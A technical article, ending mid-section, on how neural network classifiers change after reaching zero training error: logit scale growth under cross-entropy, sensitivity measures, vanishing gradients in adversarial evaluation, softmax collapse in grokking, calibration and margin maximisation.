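# Gradient norms, margins and input sensitivity after a neural network reaches zero training error

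## Zero training error, output scale and four measures of sensitivity

A neural network classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to make the network's labels match those in a training set. Large networks often reach a state called interpolation, in which they label every training example correctly. Training usually continues past that point, and as it does, the network's raw outputs grow, its weights change direction, and its response to small changes in the input alters.

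After a network reaches zero training error, further training can change it in two ways. The outputs may all grow in the same proportion, which makes the network steeper and more confident but doesn't change the label it assigns to any input. The weights may also change direction, which can move the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the assigned label switches. A measure of sensitivity may respond to either change, and several common measures do not distinguish between them.

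### Training error and training loss

For an input x and K classes, the network computes K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, and assigns the label with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for an example with correct label y. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) defines training error as the share of training examples that the network labels wrongly, and training loss as the average over the same examples of a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Training needs the substitute because the gradient of the training error is zero almost everywhere.

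For zero error, the correct logit only has to be the largest, by however little. Zero loss requires p_y to equal 1, and no finite logits achieve that. Dividing the softmax through by e^(z_y) makes this plain:

loss = log(1 + sum over i ≠ y of e^−(z_y − z_i))

Every term in the sum is positive, so the loss is positive. The loss depends mostly on the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. With two classes, an example with a gap barely above zero is classified correctly but still has a loss of about 0.69. A gap of 5 reduces the loss to 0.0067, and a gap of 10 reduces it to 0.000045.

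Networks that reach zero training error can have very different training losses. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) reports a VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) with a loss of about 0.001. The loss surface at that point still curved downwards in at least one direction, so the weights were not at a local minimum. Novak, Bahri and colleagues trained 2,160 networks to 100% training accuracy on the same images in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). The network that did best on unseen images had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than that of networks that did worse. Ishida and colleagues deliberately keep the training loss away from zero by replacing the loss L with |L − b| + b, which reverses the gradient whenever L drops below a chosen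 level b. For a small enough b, the training error can still reach zero.

### The update rules

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the training loss. In practice each step uses a random batch of examples, hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD. Write wₜ for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the batch gradient at wₜ, and η for the learning rate. Weight decay adds a slight shrinkage, with strength λ, to every step:

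wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ − η gₜ

Setting λ to zero gives plain gradient descent. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) write the shrinkage factor as 1 − λ, with the learning rate absorbed into λ, so coefficients from different papers may not be directly comparable. They also prove that for plain SGD, weight decay takes the same steps as adding a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm to the loss. This equivalence fails for the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's past size. The penalty's gradient is divided too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately from this division.

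Momentum replaces the current gradient by a running sum v of past gradients, with a coefficient β between 0 and 1:

vₜ₊₁ = β vₜ + gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η vₜ₊₁

This is the form in the documentation of PyTorch's gradient-descent routine, *SGD*. When weight decay is on, *SGD* adds λwₜ to gₜ before adding the gradient to the running sum, so the decay term also accumulates in the sum. Some other implementations multiply each gradient by η before adding it to the sum. The two forms give the same updates while η is constant, but they differ after η is reduced, because older gradients in the second form are still multiplied by the earlier, larger η.

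### Four measures of sensitivity

The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input coordinates. Its norm measures how steeply the logits respond to changes in the input. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The supremum of that factor over all inputs is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Computing it exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so Khromov and Singh use the largest value among the training examples as a lower bound. They checked this bound on a two-dimensional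 toy problem, where it was 135.8 and a dense search over a million points found 144.2.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of x to every logit can arbitrarily change the logit gradients, which make up the Jacobian, without changing the loss. A common shift affects neither the softmax output nor the predicted label. The added function cancels in the gradient of a difference between two logits, ∇(z_y − z_i), which appears in the other three measures.

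Novak and colleagues differentiate the probabilities instead of the logits and average the norm of the resulting Jacobian over test points. They found that the logit version predicted test performance less well. If small random noise of variance ε is added to each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε times the squared norm of the probability Jacobian. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4 on the decision boundary, where p is one half, and falls towards zero as the network becomes confident in either class.

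The loss input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its formula, and collecting terms puts it in a convenient shape:

∇ₓ loss = − (sum over i ≠ y of p_i ∇(z_y − z_i))

The loss gradient is a sum over the wrong classes. Each contributes the gradient of its logit difference from the correct class, weighted by its predicted probability. Multiplying all logits by some c > 1 multiplies the gradients of these differences by c. But on a correctly classified example, the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink roughly exponentially in c, so the loss gradient eventually shrinks as c grows.

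In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define the boundary distance as the length of the smallest change to the input that changes the assigned label. Unlike the other measures, it involves no derivative. It is measured in input space, whereas the logit gap is measured in output space. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this distinction explicit because both are called "margin". Rescaling the logits cannot change the boundary distance, since it depends only on which label each input receives.

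### Estimating the boundary distance

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. For a network, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) treats the exact computation as intractable and falls back, as most of this literature does, on a local approximation. Take the difference h(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x), which is zero where classes y and i tie. For a small change r to the input, h(x + r) is about h(x) + ∇h(x)·r. The shortest r that brings this to zero points straight against the gradient and has length h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖. Taking the nearest competitor gives

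boundary distance ≈ minimum over i ≠ y of (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇(z_y − z_i)‖

or, loosely, the logit gap divided by the norm of the gap's input gradient. Multiply every logit by c and the c cancels.

That cancellation bears on an argument by Jakubovitz and Giryes. They show that the estimate is at least the logit gap divided by √2 times the Frobenius norm of J, and conclude that penalising J during training should push the boundary away from the data. This follows only if the gap does not shrink along with J. Halving all the logits halves the norm of J and leaves the boundary where it was. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their penalty cut the average norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, but that drop alone does not show that the boundary moved. The evidence for improved robustness has to come from the attacks they ran against the networks.

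The approximation seems decent over short distances. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested it on networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, at points between the boundaries of two similar classifiers. The estimate was typically accurate there, and it improved as the networks grew from 938 parameters to 6.4 million. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) reported much worse results for a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes and uses a smooth activation function. It compared the estimates with distances to the nearest boundary point found by numerical search. Below a distance of 0.01, the formula gave about half the true value, and at larger distances it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

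The gradient's direction was more useful than the distance given by the formula. Moving in that direction until the label changed gave distances averaging 1.06 times those to the nearest boundary points, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid images first. DeepFool similarly takes the linear step, but then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It isn't guaranteed to find the shortest path, but because its path ends at a real change of label, the path's length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, whereas the one-step formula gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

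### A worked example

Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes. Let m be an input's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side, and let the correct logit minus the wrong logit be sm, where s is the output scale. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−sm)). With respect to the input, the gradient of the logit difference has norm s everywhere, the gradient of the loss has norm s/(1 + e^(sm)), and the gradient of the class probability has norm s/4 on the boundary.

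| Output scale s | Gradient of the logit difference | Probability gradient at the boundary | Loss input gradient at m = 1 | Loss input gradient at m = −1 | Boundary distance at m = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.033 | 4.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.00045 | almost 10 | 1 |

When s increases from 1 to 10, the sensitivity of the logits rises tenfold, as does that of the probabilities at the boundary. The sensitivity of the loss at a correctly labelled point falls by a factor of about 600, and the distance to the boundary does not change. The claim that the network became more sensitive is therefore true or false only once it specifies the measure and, for the probabilities and the loss, the point where it was taken.

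The loss input gradient is the easiest of the four measures to misread. At a correctly classified point it rises with s until about s = 1.28/m, then falls towards zero. The peak is at about s = 1.28 for a point at distance 1, but at nearly 13 for a point at distance 0.1. An average over points can hide the fall. Suppose 95 of 100 test points are at m = 1 and the other five, all misclassified, are at m = −1. As s goes from 1 to 10, the average loss input gradient rises from 0.29 to 0.50, even though the gradient has almost vanished at the 95 correctly classified points. A training set with zero error has no misclassified points, so its average eventually falls.

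In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) consider two equally frequent classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spherical spread. The ideal predicted probability then follows the same formula as in the example, with s equal to the distance between the class means divided by the variance, and its gradient peaks at s/4 on the boundary. The data determine s here because the classes overlap, so overconfidence increases the expected loss. When a network separates its training set perfectly, the data no longer limit s, so it keeps growing under cross-entropy.

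Panahi and colleagues also show that steepness is weak evidence of where the boundary lies. In their Gaussian model, cross-entropy training gives a logit that is equally steep everywhere and squared-error training gives one that is steepest at the boundary, yet the two classifiers assign identical labels. With three or more classes, the probability gradient can even reach a local minimum as one crosses the boundary.

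### Vanishing gradients and false robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels it. The usual way to look for one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a correctly labelled input and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, staying within a small permitted distance of the original. Researchers then report the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly under attack. PGD needs a usable gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the example above, an input at m = 1 with s = 10 has a gradient of 0.00045, and once the logit gap passes roughly 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the attack fails and the network looks robust even though its decision boundary is no further away than before.

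Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. They ran the same 100-step attack four times, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change the model's decisions. With the original logits, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. After rescaling, the attack worked and measured robustness fell.

An earlier case is defensive distillation, a seriously proposed defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T and then removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training at T = 100 raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack on handwritten digits succeeded only 0.45% of the time against such networks. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack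 to follow the gradient of the probabilities, divided the logits by T again so that this gradient would not vanish, and altered the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. The apparent protection came from the output scale, but vanishing gradients were only part of the reason. The original attack used logit gradients, which do not vanish, and failed because large logits magnified a flaw in how it ranked pixels.

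Across whole models, small loss gradients tend to accompany real robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured these gradients on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The gradient norm averaged 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 57 for a version trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained version kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of complementary attacks. But a small gradient on a single image does not show that the image is safe from attack. A short PGD attack on the standard network failed on 0.25% of the photographs, and the gradient norm on those averaged 0.030, far below the robust model's average. AutoAttack reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero, so those images were vulnerable too.

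Part of the remedy is to base the attack on a quantity that doesn't depend on output scale. Croce and Hein divide the logit gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so a factor common to all the logits cancels, as it does in the estimate of boundary distance. When they applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them dropped by more than ten percentage points.

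## Why cross-entropy keeps raising the output scale

Like defensive distillation, ordinary cross-entropy training enlarges the logits. Once a network labels its whole training set correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits.

### Why larger logits lower the loss

The cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + sum over i ≠ y of e^−(z_y − z_i)). Multiplying every logit by some c > 1 multiplies each difference z_y − z_i by c. If the network labels the example correctly, all these differences are positive, so every exponential term shrinks and the loss falls. A network that labels every training example correctly therefore cannot be at a minimum of the average loss, because doubling its logits would lower that loss.

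A single misclassified example breaks the argument. One of its differences is negative, the matching exponential term grows with c, and beyond some value of c the average loss rises. With two classes the best scale is easy to find. Suppose a share ε of the examples lies at distance m on the wrong side of a straight boundary and the rest at distance m on the right side. At output scale s the average loss is

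(1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−sm)) + ε log(1 + e^(sm))

and its minimum is at sm = log((1 − ε)/ε). With five errors in 100 examples, the best logit gap for the correctly classified ones is 2.9. With one error in 100 it is 4.6, and as ε goes to zero it goes to infinity.

Training changes the logits only by adjusting the weights, so rescaling the logits requires a suitable change in the weights. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, and multiplying that layer's weights and biases by c multiplies every logit by c. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this kind of weight change "naïve loss minimization". They trained small networks on modular arithmetic and compared each update with the pure scaling direction. Soon after training accuracy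 reached 100%, the two were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 would mean that the update only scaled the weights.

### The logarithmic law

The incentive to grow never disappears, but it weakens exponentially. The simplest case has one weight w and one example, and w itself is the logit gap. The loss is log(1 + e^−w). Gradient descent with very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, then follows

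dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w) ≈ e^−w

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Multiplying by e^w gives e^w dw/dt ≈ 1, so e^w grows like t. Hence w grows like log t, and the loss, which is about e^−w, falls like 1/t. Raising w from 5 to 10 takes about 22,000 units of time, and raising it from 10 to 15 takes about 3.2 million. Moving the example further from the boundary only shifts the curve: if the gap is q = wm, then dq/dt ≈ m²e^−q, and q is about log t + 2 log m.

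Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding rates for homogeneous networks of degree L:

weight norm ∝ (log t)^(1/L)

loss ∝ 1 / (t (log t)^(2 − 2/L))

The logits scale with the L-th power of the weight norm, so they grow like log t whatever the depth. A short calculation shows where the extra factor in the loss comes from. Let ρ be the weight norm, hold the direction of the weights fixed, and consider one example with gap q = γρ^L and loss e^−q. The gap changes with ρ at the rate Lq/ρ, so gradient flow gives

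dq/dt = (Lq/ρ)² e^−q

Since ρ is proportional to q^(1/L), the right-hand side is proportional to q^(2 − 2/L) e^−q. The exponential dominates the power of q, so q still grows like log t, but e^−q now includes the logarithmic factor. For L = 1 this factor disappears, leaving the one-weight result. In a real network the weights also change direction, towards a larger margin, and the theorem covers this case.

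The theorem requires a network without bias terms, a training loss already low enough to guarantee interpolation, and no weight decay. Weight decay can stop the growth at a finite scale. The theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, since its version for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth activations and suitably small steps.

The slow growth comes from the step size as much as from the loss. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, a convolutional network on MNIST reached a training loss below 10^−800 after 9,000 epochs (passes over the training set), which corresponds to logit gaps above 1,800. Adam also avoids logarithmic growth for a while, because dividing by the size of past gradients offsets the shrinking of the current gradient. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that Adam's normalised step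 keeps roughly the same size until the gradient falls to about ε, a small constant in the denominator. Until then the logits can grow without slowing down.

### Measured growth and overconfidence

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 epochs. The network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but over the last 50 epochs more training examples moved into the highest confidence band, above 96%. The researchers attributed this to "weight magnification", a growth of the weight norm that enlarges the logits. In support, they compared the norm of the network's last-layer weights with those of three networks trained with focal loss. The cross-entropy network started with the smallest norm and had the largest by epoch 250. This is indirect evidence about output scale, because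 the logits also depend on the size of the features fed into the last layer.

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tracked the average norm of the logit vector while a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The norm kept rising, reaching 12.80 on CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A larger last layer enlarges the logits for every input, so the network becomes more confident even on inputs that fit none of its labels.

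*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) compared cross-entropy with squared error on the same predictive-coding architecture, in which internal activities settle by reducing local prediction errors before the weights change. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the average logit norm was 11.52 under cross-entropy and 0.78 under squared error, with test accuracies of 78.5% and 79.0%. The squared-error target is a vector of norm 1, so a norm of 0.78 is about what one would expect. The networks trained for only 25 epochs and may not have reached interpolation, so the comparison supports the claim that the loss sets the output scale but provides little evidence about growth after zero error. The fifteenfold ratio probably also overstates the difference, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the norm but not the margins. The average margins between logits, 2.69 and 0.49, differ by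 a factor of only 5.5.

A network still makes mistakes on new data, so the output scale that minimizes the loss there is finite, and training on a set it classifies perfectly can push the scale past that point. This matches the results of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose network grew more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. After epoch 150, the loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, but the average test loss rose, entirely because of the misclassified images.

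The expected calibration error, a common measure of such overconfidence, groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Mukhoti and colleagues' cross-entropy ResNet-50, it was 4.35% on CIFAR-10 and 17.52% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Dividing the logits by 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 on CIFAR-100 minimised this error on held-out data, and these divisors show the size of the overshoot.

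### Softmax collapse

In exact arithmetic the logits could grow forever, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and standard cross-entropy code fails well before the logits become too large to store. The code first subtracts the largest logit from all the others. When the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, the correct class then contributes e^0 = 1 to the softmax denominator, and the wrong classes together contribute a tiny amount. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so adding anything below about 2^−24 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

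Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a gap of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit, and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. They define the gap as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong logits. This equals the logit gap for two classes and is at most log(K − 1) smaller for K classes.

Collapse sets only the correct logit's gradient to zero. That gradient is p_y − 1, which rounds to zero. The gradient for each wrong logit is p_i, which the computer stores without adding it to 1, so it stays nonzero until numbers begin to underflow at a logit gap of about 88. The updates still push the wrong logits down but no longer push the correct one up. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct, the true loss is 0.00000003, but standard 32-bit code returns zero for both the loss and the first logit's gradient.

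Under the one-weight law, reaching a gap of 16.6 would take about 16 million units of time. A small network trained with Adam in one of Barron and colleagues' modular-arithmetic experiments reached that gap in about 1,250 steps.

Collapse matters most in experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training set early and only much later starts to label unseen examples correctly. Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay to add numbers modulo 113 and tracked the share of training examples in collapse. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. This happened earlier with 32-bit softmax arithmetic than with 64-bit, and earliest with 16-bit. With a small enough training set, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all.

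The researchers also intervened to test the cause, since timing alone would be weak evidence. When they manually set the correct class's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, called StableMax, the networks generalised without weight decay. They also changed the optimiser to remove the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which blocks pure scaling. A transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual delay.

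Collapse can also destabilise training. In some grokking runs, the loss jumps suddenly long after the network has fitted its data. These jumps are called slingshots. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that computing just the logits and the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes them. According to Barron and colleagues, while every example is in collapse, the gradients nearly vanish and Adam's running estimate of gradient size decays. When a few examples fall back below the threshold, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by the tiny estimate, which produces a very large weight update.

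Barron and colleagues fix this by rewriting the softmax so that the small sum is never lost to rounding when it is added to 1. On one task without weight decay, the standard version climbed to 61% test accuracy, then dropped to 23% at the threshold, while the corrected version kept improving to 85%. They note that gaps this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Logit scale and delayed generalisation

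Before collapse, a large output scale may already slow generalisation. Earlier work had linked the delay in grokking to the weight norm, but a larger norm usually brings larger logits, so either could be responsible. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them in small networks that learned addition modulo 59 or 97. After each step of AdamW, a single factor rescaled the weights to a fixed norm. A fixed temperature then divided the logits before the loss, changing their scale without touching the norm. These are the median results of 12 runs for addition modulo 59:

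| Weight norm, relative to baseline | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% made generalisation take 3.4 times as long. Raising the temperature at the higher norm removed most of the added delay. By interpolation, a run with the baseline's logit scale would have taken about 5,170 steps, which removes 83% of the delay. With modulus 97, the figure was 89%. Fitting the training set took 175 to 200 steps in every row, so the higher temperature wasn't simply speeding up training.

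Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures. Logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of steps to generalisation, and adding the norm explained only another one or two percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the temperature test, because logit scale was measured when the network generalised and is partly an outcome of the run. Under squared error, logit scale stayed close to 1 at every temperature, but a larger norm still delayed generalisation by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The norm must therefore also affect generalisation in some way other than through logit scale.

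The result may not carry over to other architectures. In a transformer, raising the temperature again shortened the delay, from about 16,100 steps to 3,500. But the baseline transformer had the largest logit scale of the group and generalised fastest, in about 1,240 steps. Truong reasonably regards the transformer's logit scale as too noisy for a quantitative estimate, but these runs do not show that logit scale links norm to delay.

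Truong checked for softmax collapse by repeating two settings in 64-bit arithmetic. With the norm 15% above baseline, there was no collapse, and the network took roughly as long to generalise in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. With the norm 25% above baseline, 31% of examples collapsed in 32-bit arithmetic and the network generalised after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit version had still not generalised after 60,000. In this second setting, rounding errors apparently made the network generalise sooner, the opposite of what Prieto and colleagues found.

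### Losses that remove or weaken the incentive

Whether the output scale can settle depends on whether the loss has a minimum at finite logits. For a correctly labelled example with K classes, the main alternatives compare as follows:

| Loss | Finite optimum? | Where the logits go |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | The gap grows like log t |
| Squared error on the logits | Yes | To the target values |
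| Focal loss with exponent γ | No | The gap grows like (log t)/(1 + γ) |
| Label smoothing with share α | Yes | To a gap of log((1 − α)(K − 1)/α) |
| Logit normalisation | Yes, in direction | To a fixed direction, with the norm left free |

The growth rates are for the one-weight model under gradient flow.

Squared error usually has a target of 1 for the correct logit and 0 for the rest, so overshooting raises the loss, although the network's Lipschitz constant can still grow. These targets give far too little confidence when the logits are fed to a softmax. With 100 classes, perfectly fitted logits give the correct class a probability of only 2.7%. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) describes a rescaled version with a larger target for the correct logit. A target of 10 allows a probability of 99.6%. The paper's own loss, squentropy, adds the average squared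 value of the wrong logits to cross-entropy. This pulls the wrong logits toward zero, but the correct one can still lower the loss by growing, so there is no finite optimum. Even so, in three image experiments the last layer's weight norm stayed well below its value under cross-entropy throughout training.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the correct class's predicted probability. Both factors fall as p rises, and the loss is zero only at p = 1, so the scaling argument still applies, but the growth is slower. When p is close to 1, the loss is about (1 − p)^(1 + γ), or e^(−(1 + γ)w) in the one-weight model, so w grows like (log t)/(1 + γ). With γ = 3, the gap grows a quarter as fast in log t as it does with plain cross-entropy.

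Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss with γ = 3 cut calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 4.35% to 1.48%, while test error rose from 4.95% to 5.25%. But on a sentiment-classification task, calibration error rose from 7.37% to 16.05%. The best correction there was to double the logits, a sign that the network had become underconfident.

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the target probabilities to 1 − α for the correct class and α/(K − 1) for each of the others. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal these targets, which fixes every logit difference and so limits the output scale. With α = 0.05, the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is 5.1 for ten classes and 7.5 for 100. For two classes it is log 19, or 2.9, the same as in the example with five errors in 100, where the misclassified examples limit the scale.

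Wei and colleagues' logit normalisation divides the logit vector by its norm and by a constant τ before applying cross-entropy, so the loss depends only on the vector's direction. They prove that the loss cannot go below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)), though its exact minimum is higher. In a vector of norm 1, the correct logit can exceed the largest wrong one by at most √(K/(K − 1)), which happens when all the wrong logits are equal. Dividing by τ gives the largest normalised gap, which is about 26 for ten classes and their usual τ of 0.04. This gap is finite, but it is larger than the gap at which a 32-bit softmax collapses.

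### Rescaling after training and changing the loss

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen on held-out data after training. For the ResNet-50 models that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, this cut the calibration error from 4.35% to 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.52% to 3.42% on CIFAR-100. Like any rescaling of the logits, it doesn't change the accuracy or the decision boundary.

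A single temperature T corrects confidence on average but can make it less informative about individual examples. When Cacioli divided the logits of the cross-entropy networks by about 15, to match the scale of the squared-error networks, the probability that a correct prediction had a larger confidence margin than an incorrect one fell from 0.841 to 0.789. With more than two classes, rescaling can change which of two examples has the higher confidence.

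Dividing the logits by a constant temperature during training differs from doing so afterwards, because the weights can adjust. Cross-entropy still has no finite optimum on a perfectly fitted training set, so the logits can grow to cancel the division, as they did under defensive distillation. The temperature can also change the course of training, as it did in Truong's experiments.

Changing the loss does not always change the decision boundary. In a two-dimensional test by Mukhoti and colleagues, a linear classifier learned the same boundary under cross-entropy and focal loss, with smaller weights under focal loss. They had flipped 10% of the labels, so even cross-entropy had a finite optimum. Hui and colleagues trained a small network on two interleaved spirals and found visibly different boundaries under cross-entropy, squared error and squentropy, although all three reached 100% training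 accuracy. The boundary looked smoothest under squentropy, but this was one artificial data set, and test accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues' measurements give firmer evidence that a new loss can do more than rescale the old network. Under cross-entropy, the average logit norm was 1.2 times as large on CIFAR-10 images as on house numbers. Under logit normalisation it was three times as large, at 1.48 and 0.49. Dividing all the logits by one number cannot change that ratio. Small logits alone did not produce the difference. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on the logit norm to cross-entropy, the norms fell to 1.90 and 1.74, and the two kinds of image were harder to distinguish by the network's confidence than under plain cross-entropy.

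## Which direction the weights take: margin maximisation

To move the decision boundary, training has to change the direction of the weights, not just their scale. The direction keeps changing long after interpolation because the growing output scale also changes which examples dominate the gradient.

### The linear result

A linear classifier for two classes computes w·x and predicts a label from its sign. If we write the labels as +1 and −1 and multiply each input by its label, then w·x is the logit gap, and a classifier that makes no mistakes has w·x > 0 for every example. The data are linearly separable if some w satisfies this condition, in which case infinitely many directions usually do.

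The distance from an example to the boundary is w·x/‖w‖. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) picks the direction that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Equivalently, its solution ŵ minimises ‖w‖ subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example n. The support vectors are the examples closest to the boundary, for which ŵ·xₙ = 1.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up in the SVM's direction, although neither the norm nor the margin appears in the loss. For any separable data set, any starting point and a small enough constant learning rate,

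w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t)

where the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than log log t for the others. The norm of w therefore goes to infinity, while w/‖w‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

With the exponential loss, e^(−w·x), which cross-entropy approaches when w·x is large, the negative gradient is the sum of the examples xₙ, each multiplied by e^(−w·xₙ). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. At a weight norm of 5, the closer example's coefficient is 12 times the other's. At a norm of 10 the ratio is 148, and at 20 it is about 22,000. As the norm grows, only the examples closest to the boundary still contribute. Up to scale, w therefore becomes a sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the SVM solution.

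The argument depends on the loss having an exponential tail. If the loss fell like 1/q in the gap q, each training point's weight in the gradient would fall like 1/q², and the ratio in the example would be 2.25 at every norm. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

With more than two classes and cross-entropy, the limit is the multi-class SVM. A bias term changes the limit slightly because gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight. The limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual SVM leaves b out of the objective.

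### An example with two points

Take the exponential loss, start from w = 0, and use two label-adjusted examples, (1, 0) and (0, 3). The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−3w₂), so the two weights evolve separately under gradient flow:

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), which gives w₁ = ln(1 + t)

dw₂/dt = 3e^(−3w₂), which gives w₂ = ln(1 + 9t)/3

The SVM solution is (1, 1/3), since both constraints hold with equality there. The gradient of w·x with respect to the input x is w, so the norm of w is also the steepness of the output.

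| Time t | Loss | Weight norm (steepness) | Boundary distance of (1, 0) | Boundary distance of (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 2 | near 0 | 0.32 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| 10⁴ | 0.00011 | 10.0 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
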